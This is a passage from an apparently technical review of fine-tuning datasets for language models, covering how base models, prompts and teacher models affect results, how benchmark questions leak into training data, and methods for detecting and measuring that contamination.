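| OpenThoughts3 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| math-gpt-4o | 12 | 17 | 1 | 20 |
| Tulu 3 personas | 13 | 20 | 3 | 22 |

In mathematics, the datasets ranked in much the same order on both base models. But on general tasks, the best dataset for Qwen2.5 was among the worst for Qwen3.

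With only 23 datasets, however, a correlation has to be beyond roughly ±0.41 to be significant at the 5% level. Of the four correlations, only the one for mathematics clearly differs from zero. So the results show no reliable agreement on code and general tasks, but they don't show that data that helps Qwen2.5 tends to hurt Qwen3.

The team's explanation for the general tasks is that Qwen3 had already learned common instruction patterns before fine-tuning. But scores on these tasks were close together, so small random differences could also have reordered the datasets. Another possible explanation is that the training recipe changed along with the base model, because the published settings for Qwen3 include only the long-reasoning recipe. If the team used that recipe for every dataset, the learning rate for ordinary datasets was ten times as high on Qwen3 as on Qwen2.5. The changes in rank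 fit this explanation, since the datasets that fell furthest have answers of ordinary length and those that rose furthest contain long traces.

The size of a gain also depends on the base model. Fine-tuning on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a very large collection of reasoning traces, raised Llama's average mathematics score by 58.5 percentage points, to 74.5%, and Qwen2.5's by 37.7 points, to 77.4%. The gains differ by about 21 points but the final scores by less than 3, so two papers that each tested one of these models and reported only the gain would seem to disagree about the same dataset.

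### Long responses and small datasets

On Qwen2.5, the average length of a dataset's responses correlated at 0.81 with its mathematics score and at −0.29 with its code score. The team concludes that models learn more from detailed reasoning than from concise answers, at least in mathematics. That is plausible, but datasets with long responses also supply more tokens, usually come from newer teacher models, and in this study had their own training recipe.

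Guha and colleagues ran a closer test while building OpenThoughts3. They generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and trained on 31,600 of them. Training on randomly selected answers gave an average of 64.8% on mathematics tests, and training on the shortest answers gave 63.7%, with standard errors of about one point. Length therefore made little difference among answers from the same teacher. Even R1's short answers are probably quite long, so this doesn't show that a two-line answer would work as well as a reasoning trace. But it suggests that much of the 0.81 correlation comes from which model wrote the long responses.

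Some datasets are small by design. LIMA (2023) made the case that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough for general chat, and LIMO (2025) did the same for mathematics with 817. *OpenDataArena* measures a dataset's efficiency as

efficiency = (score after fine-tuning − score of the base model) / number of examples

LIMA and LIMO did very well on this measure, but it favours small datasets almost automatically. If LIMO raised a score by one point, its efficiency would be 18 times that of a dataset whose 558,000 examples raised the score by 37.7 points.

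Models fine-tuned on LIMA or LIMO often had lower final scores than models fine-tuned on larger datasets, and fine-tuning on LIMO lowered Llama 3.1's mathematics score. The team does not report the size of the drop. They conclude that weaker base models need more data.

Another possibility is that Llama got too little training. Three epochs of 817 examples in batches of 32 is fewer than 80 updates. Guha and colleagues use 13 epochs for datasets of under 1,000 examples, which would give LIMO more than 330 updates. Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments with repeated examples also make undertraining a serious possibility. The LIMO result therefore shows that three epochs of 817 examples were not enough for Llama 3.1, but more epochs might have changed the result.

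Results for such small datasets may also be unstable. On Qwen2.5, LIMO came fourth of the 23 datasets overall, while a revised version with 800 examples came last.

Size can't fully explain LIMO's weaker results, though. Guha and colleagues adjusted the number of epochs and the learning rate to the size of each dataset and still found that OpenThoughts3 outperformed both LIMO and s1.1, another small curated set, across a range of sizes in mathematics, programming and science. In these tests, picking examples by hand had no advantage over a well-tuned automatic pipeline.

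### Prompts from people and from models

The same project includes the broadest controlled comparison of human-written and synthetic prompts. Guha and colleagues gathered 62 sources of questions. People wrote the questions in some sources and models wrote them in others, sometimes from existing material such as web pages. The researchers took 31,600 questions from each source, repeating questions where a source had too few. DeepSeek-R1 answered all of them, even those that already had answers. Every run started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers removed examples that closely resembled benchmark questions.

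In mathematics, the best synthetic source, OpenMath-2-Math, roughly tied with NuminaMath, a collection of human-written problems. They led to average scores of 58.8% and 58.5% on mathematics tests. In code, human-written questions did best, with 27.5% for problems from programming competitions and 25.3% for code golf, in which people try to write the shortest possible program. In science, questions that a model extracted from organic chemistry textbooks led to a score of 45.3%, slightly ahead of the 43.2% for human-written physics questions from the forum site StackExchange.

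Guha and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kind of source did best. The choice of source mattered far more than whether people or models wrote the questions. The average score across all tests was 17.2 percentage points higher with the best code source than with the worst.

The tie in mathematics may partly reflect the two sources' shared origin. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) trace both NuminaMath and the OpenMath data back to the MATH dataset. One of the three mathematics tests, MATH500, consists of questions from MATH's test portion, so both sources probably gave the model some practice with that style of question.

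Ma and colleagues found a clearer advantage for human prompts. Models trained on them scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher on MT-Bench than models trained on Magpie's prompts, with the same teacher and number of examples. They removed repeated prompts from their data but don't report checking for MT-Bench questions. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*, observe that many public instruction datasets contain questions from MT-Bench and from AlpacaEval, another test of chat ability. A chatbot user could easily have pasted in a benchmark question. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, so a few leaked questions could account for a noticeable part of the gap.

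Ma and colleagues also compared their data with Tulu 3, part of a series of instruction mixtures that began with the *Camels* study and combines human-written and synthetic material. OLMo-2 13B, as fine-tuned by its developer on a Tulu 3 mixture, scored 5.92 on MT-Bench. Fine-tuning on Ma and colleagues' human-written prompts produced a higher score, 6.49, when the responses came from Llama-3.1-405B, but a lower one, 5.44, when they came from Gemma-2-27B.

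#### Rankings without matched sizes or teachers

Most published comparisons are less controlled than these. Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on ten public datasets without matching their sizes or teacher models. On AlpacaEval, which uses a judge model, Magpie scored 22.7%, WildChat 14.6%, the Tulu 2 mixture 9.9% and UltraChat 8.3%. WildChat, whose prompts were written by people, thus scored below Magpie but above UltraChat, both of which are wholly synthetic. Magpie also had a newer teacher than UltraChat, whose responses came from GPT-3.5.

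Size doesn't explain this ranking well either. GenQA, with 6.47 million examples, scored 9.1%, less than half as much as Magpie with 300,000.

Du and colleagues' own synthetic dataset scored 36.2%, higher than any of the ten. They removed anything from it that closely resembled an AlpacaEval or MT-Bench question, but describe no such filtering for the other datasets. Any leaked AlpacaEval questions would therefore have raised the other datasets' scores, so leakage is unlikely to explain the lead on that test. However, their dataset was nearly five times the size of Magpie, and they did not filter it against their other test, Arena-Hard.

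*OpenDataArena*, which mostly uses questions with definite answers, ranks Tulu above Magpie. Of the 23 datasets, Tulu 3's main mixture ranked 10th overall on Qwen2.5 and 11th on Qwen3. Two Magpie reasoning datasets ranked 15th and 16th on Qwen2.5, and 21st and 15th on Qwen3. Du and colleagues used different versions of both Tulu and Magpie, and the Tulu mixture here is roughly four to six times as large as the Magpie sets. The tests, the versions or the sizes could explain the reversal.

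Scores from separate papers are even harder to compare. The *Infinity Instruct* study by Li and colleagues and the one by Ma and colleagues both fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three of the same public collections and used MT-Bench:

| Dataset | *Infinity Instruct* | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (versions may differ) | 8.2 | 6.40 |
| UltraChat | 6.7 | 5.13 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.2 | 4.10 to 4.15 |

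The order is the same in both papers, but the scores in *Infinity Instruct* are about 1 to 1.8 points higher. That gap is larger than the advantage Ma and colleagues found for human prompts. A developer who compared scores across the two papers could easily mistake a difference in training or grading for a difference in data.

When Ma and colleagues paired the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M with new responses from Llama-3.1-405B, the resulting dataset beat every version of Magpie on this base model. The low position of the original LMSYS-Chat-1M is therefore also no evidence against its prompts.

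### Responses from different teachers

The differences are often larger when the prompts stay the same and only the teacher changes. Guha and colleagues had three reasoning models answer the same kind of mathematics questions. The model trained on QwQ-32B's answers averaged 71.6% on mathematics tests, against 64.8% with DeepSeek-R1 and 49.0% with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. QwQ-32B was the best teacher even though R1 scores higher on several of their benchmarks, including by 23 points on one set of entrance-exam questions. The 22.6-point gap between the best and worst teachers is far larger than the 0.3-point gap between the best synthetic and the best human-written mathematics questions.

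A more recent experiment also found that the strongest model can be the worst teacher. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trains students on the same questions with answers from different teachers, then tests them on CL-bench, which measures learning from supplied context. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0% on the test but produced the weakest student, at 19.7%. Qwen3.8-2.4T, which scored 23.9%, produced the best student, at 22.8%. The starting model had scored 13.7%, so the gap between the best and worst students was about a third of the best student's gain.

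Reinforcement learning after SFT largely removed the differences between students on CL-bench. On a related test, CL-bench Life, the student of the teacher model Qwen3.8-2.4T still scored higher than the student of GLM-5.2 (13.8% vs. 9.1%). A developer who plans further training should therefore also compare datasets after that training.

Further training can make a model a better teacher. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026), two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct answered the same 250,333 user prompts. One had only been through SFT, and the other had also been through preference training and reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both performed better when fine-tuned on the fully trained version's responses. This doesn't contradict the results for QwQ and Kimi, because different models also differ in the style and length of their responses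 and in their similarity to the student.

Training on answers that look better does not necessarily produce a better model, either. When Guha and colleagues used a GPT model to check the mathematics answers and kept those that passed, the average score was 61.4%, compared with 64.8% for a random selection. None of their filters clearly beat keeping all the answers.

Experiments with fixed prompts also partly control for leakage. If a benchmark question is among the prompts, it appears in the data from every teacher, so its presence alone can't explain why one teacher's data did better. However, one teacher may answer the leaked questions correctly more often than another. Comparisons of different prompts lack this control, because one set may contain test questions that the other doesn't.

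People wrote none of the responses in these controlled experiments, so the question of whether a company should hire annotators remains open.

### Leaked questions in high-ranking datasets

*OpenDataArena* argues that, because it fixes the base model and training settings, any difference in scores comes from the dataset. That is right, except for differences caused by chance or by the two training recipes. But any leaked test questions are part of the dataset too, so fixed settings can't show whether a higher score comes from leakage or from better data.

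Suppose a share f of a benchmark's questions is in the training data. Let u be the model's accuracy on questions it has not seen and s its accuracy on the leaked ones. If the leaked questions are otherwise typical, its overall accuracy is

A = (1 − f)u + fs

Leakage then adds f(s − u) to the score, which can never be more than f.

Benchmark leakage is a concern for *OpenDataArena*. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled ranked first in mathematics on both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and third in code on Qwen2.5. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li and colleagues found that this dataset contains exact copies of 28.9% of the questions in Omni-MATH, a competition benchmark, and 44.6% of those in version 5 of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. *OpenDataArena* uses both benchmarks to rank datasets. Among the 23 datasets discussed above, three others in the top seven for mathematics on Qwen2.5 also contain Omni-MATH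 questions: SYNTHETIC-2, Light-R1 and Fast-Math-R1.

Omni-MATH is one of nine mathematics benchmarks in the project. If all nine count equally, the formula gives a rough limit of 28.9 / 9, or 3.2 percentage points, on how much the copied questions could add to AM-Thinking's average. Its gain on Qwen2.5 was 37.7 points, so these copies can't explain most of it, although 3 points could still change its rank.

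Leakage is a bigger concern for code. LiveCodeBench is one of four code benchmarks, so its copied questions could account for at most 44.6 / 4, or 11.1 points, of the 18.5-point gain. This assumes that the project used the same 101 LiveCodeBench questions that Li and colleagues checked. The true effect is probably smaller, because the model would have solved some of the copied questions anyway. If it could solve 60% of them before training on them and all of them afterward, the copies would add about 4.5 points to the average.

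These limits cover only the direct effect of exact copies. Leakage could have a larger effect if the training data also includes reworded test questions, or if leaked questions help the model answer similar ones. The strong agreement between the mathematics rankings on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 doesn't rule out leakage, because both models trained on the same copied questions.

A dataset can rank highly without these particular copies. OmniThought-0528 came second in mathematics on both Qwen models, and Li and colleagues list no exact matches between it and either Omni-MATH or LiveCodeBench. But they report matches for only five benchmarks, and *OpenDataArena* uses only those two of the five. Leaked questions from its other 20 benchmarks could still have raised scores in the rankings, and this would not be detectable from these figures.

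## Searching the training data for test questions

Li and colleagues found the leaked questions in those high-ranking datasets by exact matching, which cannot detect reworded questions. Three other methods search more broadly, and one pair of questions shows how each works. The test question is the one about the baker: "A baker makes 48 rolls and sells three quarters of them. How many rolls are left?" The training item is its semantic duplicate, about a theatre with 48 seats, 75% of them taken.

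### Shared word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. To search with 13-grams, a program removes punctuation, converts the text to lowercase, lists every run of 13 words in the test question and looks for each run in the training data. The baker's question has 16 words, so it has four 13-grams, all of which appear in an exact duplicate. The theatre item contains none of them, because the longest runs it shares with the baker's question are two words long ("of them" and "how many").

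A much smaller change can also make the search miss a copied question. If a training item repeats the baker's question with "3/4" in place of "three quarters", only seven unchanged words remain on each side, so even an 8-gram search finds nothing. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. A 10-gram search misses a reworded question about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs, although her name and the numbers stay the same.

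The choice of n is a compromise, because short n-grams flag ordinary phrases and long ones cannot match short questions. MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, includes the problem "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere." This instruction has only ten words, so it contains no 13-gram to search for.

A search can also require a minimum share of the test question to match. If G(t) is the set of n-grams in test question t and G(x) is the set in training item x, the share is

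coverage = |G(t) ∩ G(x)| / |G(t)|

A 2,000-word conversation that includes the baker's question has a coverage of 1. Jaccard similarity, which is commonly used to remove near-identical documents, instead divides by the number of n-grams that appear in either text. Its value for the same conversation is about 0.002, so it is a poor way to find a short question inside a long text.

N-gram searches also produce false matches. Yang and colleagues show two different questions about group theory that have the same four answer options, each a combination of "true" and "false". The options alone are long enough for a 10-gram match. Comparing only the questions avoids this problem.

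Researchers therefore also have to decide which text to compare. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked a synthetic dataset of command-line work against ten sets of test material. They compared only the question for GSM8K and the complete instruction for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Comparing questions alone can miss a training item that contains a benchmark's solution without its question.

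### Embedding similarity

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. For vectors u and v, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The search flags every pair whose similarity is above a chosen threshold.

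The baker's question and the theatre item would probably be fairly similar by this measure, since both are short problems about a fraction of 48. But a third question, "A baker makes 48 rolls and burns three of them. How many rolls are left?", might well be closer to the test question than the theatre item is, even though it needs a different calculation. A threshold low enough to flag the theatre item could then flag this third question too.

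No single threshold suits every subject. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 could work for abstract algebra but made reworded sociology questions hard to find. At 0.4, the search wrongly flagged many algebra questions.

One way to set a threshold is to sample pairs at different levels of similarity and check how many are duplicates at each level. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for two programming benchmarks, using a language model to label 128,408 pairs. Below a similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. They suggest a threshold of 0.5 to 0.6, but these values apply to one embedding model and programming problems.

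Duplicates are also rare, so even a search with a low error rate can return far more false matches than real ones. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that, for any given MBPP problem, about 4 in every 10,000 examples in the training data they searched are duplicates. At that rate, a dataset of 100,000 examples contains 40 duplicates of one problem. A search that finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other examples would return 38 duplicates and about 1,000 false matches.

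### Retrieval followed by a judge

Yang and colleagues proposed using embeddings only to select candidate matches. For each test question, a program retrieves the k most similar training items. A judge model then decides whether each pair is the same problem. With 500 test questions and 100,000 training items there are 50 million possible pairs, but with k = 100 the judge checks only 50,000. A good judge should match the baker and theatre questions, because both ask for a quarter of 48.

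To compare the methods, they built sets of 200 pairs, half of them test questions with reworded versions and half random pairs. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates) and recall (the share of duplicates flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | US history, reworded in English | US history, translated into Chinese | HumanEval, reworded in Python | HumanEval, translated into C |
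|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-grams | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings (an English-language model) | 0.805 | 0 | 0.938 | 0.774 |
| Retrieval and judge | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.974 |

The zeros for 10-grams are less surprising given that the procedure kept rewording each question until a detector such as an n-gram check no longer flagged it. They show that rewording can defeat the check, but not how often ordinary rewording does. The judge's scores may also overstate its accuracy in a real search, because random pairs are easy to reject. In a real search, the judge is given the most similar training items, including problems like the one about the burnt rolls.

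The judge also cannot find a duplicate that the retrieval step leaves out. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked only the closest training item to each problem, they found duplicates for 28.4% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a programming competition site. With the 100 closest items, the figure was 75.9%. A study that reports low overlap should therefore also report how many items it retrieved per question.

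### What a large search found in Olmo 3's data

Those CodeForces figures come from Spiesberger and colleagues, who searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. Computing the embeddings took two days on eight high-end graphics processors. A small Gemini model judged the retrieved pairs, and a larger one rechecked the pairs the small one flagged.

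The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the 1,000 puzzles in ZebraLogic, a test of logical reasoning for which the Olmo team reports a score. The copies were in the reinforcement-learning data, so a search of the SFT data alone would have missed them. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. For MuSR, a benchmark that includes murder mysteries, the researchers found no duplicates.

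The figures for the programming benchmarks depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. The researchers had a language model sort 2,350 of the pairs by type:

| Relation of the training item to the test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Translated into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
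| The complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A differently stated problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The last row is the largest for both benchmarks, and some researchers would call much of it ordinary practice. One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The search matched it with a training exercise on finding the largest sum of any stretch of a list. The same algorithm solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but noticing that may be the hardest part of the test problem.

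Even the closer matches could have arisen without copying. Any large collection of programs will probably include one that calculates the volume of a sphere. The MBPP result is therefore better evidence that the benchmark consists of common exercises than that it leaked into the training data.

#### How often the judge was wrong

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the judge. It flagged at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled equivalent or nearly identical. When the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs in any non-duplicate category.

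Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, because the judge misses more duplicates than it falsely reports and they searched only part of the pretraining data. That is reasonable for the share of pairs that are duplicates, but less secure for the share of test problems with at least one duplicate, because a single false match is enough to count a problem as duplicated. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of non-duplicates and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one in 100. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is still about 10%.

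False matches hardly affect the result for MBPP, because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, far more than the error rate could produce. They could matter for CodeForces, where the search found only a few duplicates per problem. The second judge should have removed some of them, but the published error rates seem to describe only the first judge. On CodeForces, the first judge accepted none of the 46 hand-labelled pairs that were unrelated or shared only a technique, but 46 pairs are too few to rule out an error rate of a few per cent.

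### Decontamination rules in use

Decontamination means searching the training data for test questions and removing the matches. Developers mostly do this by matching text, and they don't agree on how long a match has to be. Spiesberger and colleagues collected the rules that developers had disclosed and applied several of them to the duplicates found in Olmo 3's data:

| Model | Disclosed rule | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
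|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4 | Shared string of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3 | 13-grams, then further checks on the matches | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact and partial matches, and 20-grams | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 13-grams | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10-grams | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 | N-grams and an unspecified semantic method | Not tested | Not tested |

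No single method removed more than about 6.5% of the duplicates. All the methods tested, including some not in the table, together removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

These percentages probably understate how useful the filters are on raw data. The Olmo team had already decontaminated its data, so many of the copies that text matching can catch may have been removed before the search. Most of the remaining pairs are differently worded problems with the same algorithm, which text matching can't be expected to find. But the filters also missed many close copies. About 15% of the CodeForces pairs were nearly word for word, more than twice the share that the best filter removed.

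A developer also has to decide whether to delete only the matching examples or the whole dataset that contains them. Deleting only the matches keeps more data but leaves in any reworded copies that the search missed. As a compromise, the developer can drop only the datasets that contain more than a set share of a benchmark's questions, such as 2%. For a benchmark of 500 questions, the developer would still keep a dataset that contains 10 of them, and five such datasets, each with different questions, could together leak 50.

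### Leakage inherited from earlier datasets

Data lineage is the record of the earlier datasets that a dataset was built from. It can show where to search, since a dataset that includes a contaminated source may inherit that source's test questions. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li and colleagues started with 83 widely used post-training datasets and reconstructed a family tree of 430 datasets, including the original 83, with 971 links between them.

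Language models read each dataset's documentation, papers and related web pages. They recorded every source, how the dataset used it, the supporting evidence and a confidence level. People reviewed the uncertain links. The researchers then looked for exact copies of benchmark questions in the datasets and found leakage in 19, across five benchmarks. (That isn't 19 of the original 83, because some of the 19 are earlier sources.)

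| Dataset | Benchmark | Share of the benchmark copied | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.3% | Directly |
| DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, version 5 | 88.1% | Directly |
| DeepScaleR | Omni-MATH | 79.5% | Directly |
| Open-Platypus | SciBench (university science) | 76.2% | Directly |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | SciBench | 66.1% | Through Open-Platypus |
| Big-Math | Omni-MATH | 58.0% | Directly |
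| Caco-1.3M | Omni-MATH | 37.95% | Through DeepScaleR and Big-Math |
| OmniThought-0528 | TheoremQA (applying theorems) | 4.4% | Through several generations of datasets |

Caco-1.3M contains 1,672 of Omni-MATH's 4,406 questions. They came from DeepScaleR and Big-Math, two of its sources that had both incorporated Omni-MATH. A developer who read only Caco's own list of sources would not see the benchmark there.

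A dataset's family tree doesn't show how many of a benchmark's questions the dataset contains, so researchers still have to search the text to get a leakage rate. LIMO, the small mathematics dataset, also descends from Omni-MATH through DeepScaleR, but its 817 examples could include at most 19% of the benchmark. Light-R1 took data from LIMO and directly from Omni-MATH, yet it contains only 2.8% of the benchmark's questions.

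Tracing a dataset's lineage has an advantage over searching for matching text when later developers rewrite the questions, because the link to the source remains even if no text matches. But it depends on honest and complete documentation, so it misses any source a developer doesn't disclose.

### How synthetic data acquires test questions

Public datasets mostly pick up benchmark questions through this kind of reuse. Synthetic datasets can too, because many pair existing prompts with new responses. Benchmark questions can also enter synthetic datasets in two other ways.

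The first is through seed questions, which a teacher model rewrites or uses as examples. The seeds can resemble test questions even if the developer uses only a benchmark's training portion. Yang and colleagues found that 79 training questions in the MATH benchmark were reworded test questions. One asks how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 11, and the matching test question asks how many are multiples of 11. In GSM8K, they found a training question and a test question that differ mainly in the names and numbers. A teacher that rewrites such a seed could produce something even closer to the test question.

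The other route is the one that Sainz and colleagues described, through a teacher that saw the benchmark in its own training. The evidence for it is suggestive:

- Teachers have been exposed to test questions. Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that 25% of HumanEval, the programming benchmark, had contaminated GPT-4's training data.
- Test questions turn up in data that teachers wrote. CodeAlpaca is a set of 20,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated by the Self-Instruct method. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems in it, or 12.8% of the benchmark. They also note that the developers of Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, found synthetic training data that resembled HumanEval problems but that n-gram matching could not detect.

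Neither finding shows that the teacher reproduced memorized problems. One CodeAlpaca match is to sum the numbers from 1 to n, which is among the first exercises in many programming courses. The teacher could easily have generated it independently, or a seed task could have prompted it.

A more direct test would be to have two teachers generate data from the same seeds, one trained before the benchmark's release and one after. If only the newer teacher's data contained many duplicates of test questions, memorization would be a likely explanation, although a stronger teacher might also write more benchmark-like problems. Matches in arbitrary details, such as an unusual name and the same numbers, would be harder to explain by chance. Researchers can also test the teacher for memorized questions.

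A duplicate in a synthetic dataset can spread to other datasets built from it. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 13 HumanEval problems, or 7.9% of the benchmark, in Evol-Instruct-Code. Li and colleagues trace a version of this dataset back to CodeAlpaca, so some of the overlap may have come from there rather than from the teacher model that the developers of Evol-Instruct-Code used.

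### Searching both datasets in the same way

Neither public nor synthetic instruction data reliably contains fewer test questions. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 76 MMLU questions in a part of FLAN, which consists largely of existing research data, and of 75 in a WizardLM Evol-Instruct dataset, which is synthetic. Each count is about 0.5% of the benchmark.

A comparison therefore has to search both datasets the same way, with the same number of retrieved items, the same judge and the same rule for what counts as a match. Filtering only one dataset would favour the other.

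Even the same search can be unfair if it only matches text. Suppose a public and a synthetic dataset each contain duplicates of 50 questions from a 500-question benchmark, but the public one copied most of them and the synthetic one reworded most of them. These numbers are invented:

| | Public dataset | Synthetic dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Questions copied word for word | 40 | 5 |
| Questions reworded | 10 | 45 |
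| Questions remaining after an n-gram filter | 10 (2%) | 45 (9%) |

Before filtering, the two datasets have the same amount of leakage. After filtering, the synthetic dataset has more than four times as much as the public one, yet one could truthfully report that both went through the same decontamination. Searching with retrieval and a judge would reduce this bias. The judge should not be told which dataset an item came from.

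Results should also give the share of the benchmark affected, not just the share of the training data. The 21 HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca are 12.8% of the benchmark but only about 0.1% of CodeAlpaca's examples, if each appears once.

### Why an overlap is not a measure of its effect

Even a perfect search would show only how many test questions are in the training data, not how many points they added to the score. The model might have solved some of them anyway, especially since Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates. The training data may also contain wrong responses to these questions. But Spiesberger and colleagues also found that training on duplicates of some questions can raise scores on others from the same benchmark.

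In Olmo 3's results on ZebraLogic, the size of the overlap was a poor guide to the gain in score. The model scored 18% after SFT, 28.4% after preference training and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Preference training added 10.4 percentage points, and the researchers found no ZebraLogic puzzles in the data for that stage. The reinforcement learning data included about half the benchmark, but the score rose by only 4.5 points. If the copied puzzles were typical and the model had learned to solve all of them, its score would have risen by about 35 points. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the 4.5-point rise, but the same stage also trained the model on other problems. Only a second training run without the puzzles could show how much of the rise came from the copies.

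## Experiments that add overlap on purpose

To find out how much copied test questions add to a score, researchers can add copies on purpose. They pick test questions at random and put copies or reworded versions into one training set, while a second set keeps ordinary examples in those places. They then fine-tune the same base model on each set. Apart from chance, any difference between the two models' scores comes from the added overlap, and the researchers know how much they added.

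The random choice matters because real leaks aren't random. For example, easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates in Olmo 3's data, and a model would do better on them even without having seen them. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers plant some test questions at known, random rates during training so they can later estimate how much leakage has inflated a score.

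### Seen, unseen and control questions

The most informative design splits a benchmark into two random halves and compares two fine-tuned models. One model's training data has planted overlap with only one half, called the seen half, and the other model's training data is clean. Both models then take the seen half, the unseen half and a control benchmark, which tests the same skill but has no overlap with the training data. The gain on each test is the score of the model with planted overlap minus the score of the clean model.

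| Gain on seen questions | Gain on unseen questions | Gain on the control | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The model memorized particular questions |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model learned the benchmark, but not the wider skill |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model improved more widely |

Suppose the question about the baker's 48 rolls is in the seen half. A model that has memorized "12" answers one more question correctly. A model that has learned how this benchmark phrases its problems, and that the answers are always small whole numbers, also does better on the unseen half. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. Only a model that has become better at fractions should do better on a different arithmetic test.

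Real results often combine these effects. The seen gain minus the unseen gain roughly estimates memorization, and the unseen gain minus the control gain roughly estimates what the model learned that helps only on that benchmark. The second estimate is less reliable because a percentage point may be harder to gain on one benchmark than on another. It also needs a control on which the score can move. If the model is close to guessing on the control, we can learn almost nothing from a flat score.

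Wei and colleagues treat a gain on unseen questions as part of generalization and don't correct for it. That is defensible if the benchmark's questions are the task the developer cares about. But a developer choosing between datasets usually wants a broader skill, which the unseen half tests poorly because its questions share a source and style with the planted ones.

### Reworded test questions in 2023

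Yang and colleagues ran a simpler version of this experiment. They trained models on complete test sets, which they had reworded to get past text-matching filters. For the 13-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 on the first two benchmarks and CodeLlama on the third, the scores were:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on reworded questions | After training on the test set itself |
|---|---|---|---|
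| MMLU (knowledge) | 54.8% | 85.9% | 100% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 28.7% | 95.3% | 100% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.0% | 81.1% | 100% |

These scores matched or beat those of GPT-4, then the leading model, which scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Models with 7 billion parameters made similar gains. The experiment showed that a dataset can pass an n-gram filter and still contain enough of a benchmark to make scores on it meaningless.

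The effect depended on how closely the training items resembled the test. On HumanEval, which asks for Python programs, training on Python rewrites raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 45.1 points, but training on translations into C raised it by only 12.2. On MMLU, the score was higher when the researchers reworded the questions but left the answer options unchanged (89.9%) than when they reworded both.

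The experiment can't show what the models learned, because Yang and colleagues reworded every test question for training, held none out for comparison, and had no control benchmark. On MMLU and GSM8K, they also gave the original models five worked examples in the prompt and the fine-tuned models none, though that difference can't explain a 67-point jump on GSM8K. The exposure to test questions was also far greater than in any accidental leak. For MMLU, the models trained only on reworded test questions and went through them 16 times.

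### Mysteries, logic puzzles and short programs

To run the missing tests, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half the items in each of three benchmarks. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. For comparison, they also trained on the items in Olmo 3's own data that were most similar to each benchmark without being duplicates.

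| Benchmark and control | Training data | Seen | Unseen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, with TrueDetective | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Same mystery, new story | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
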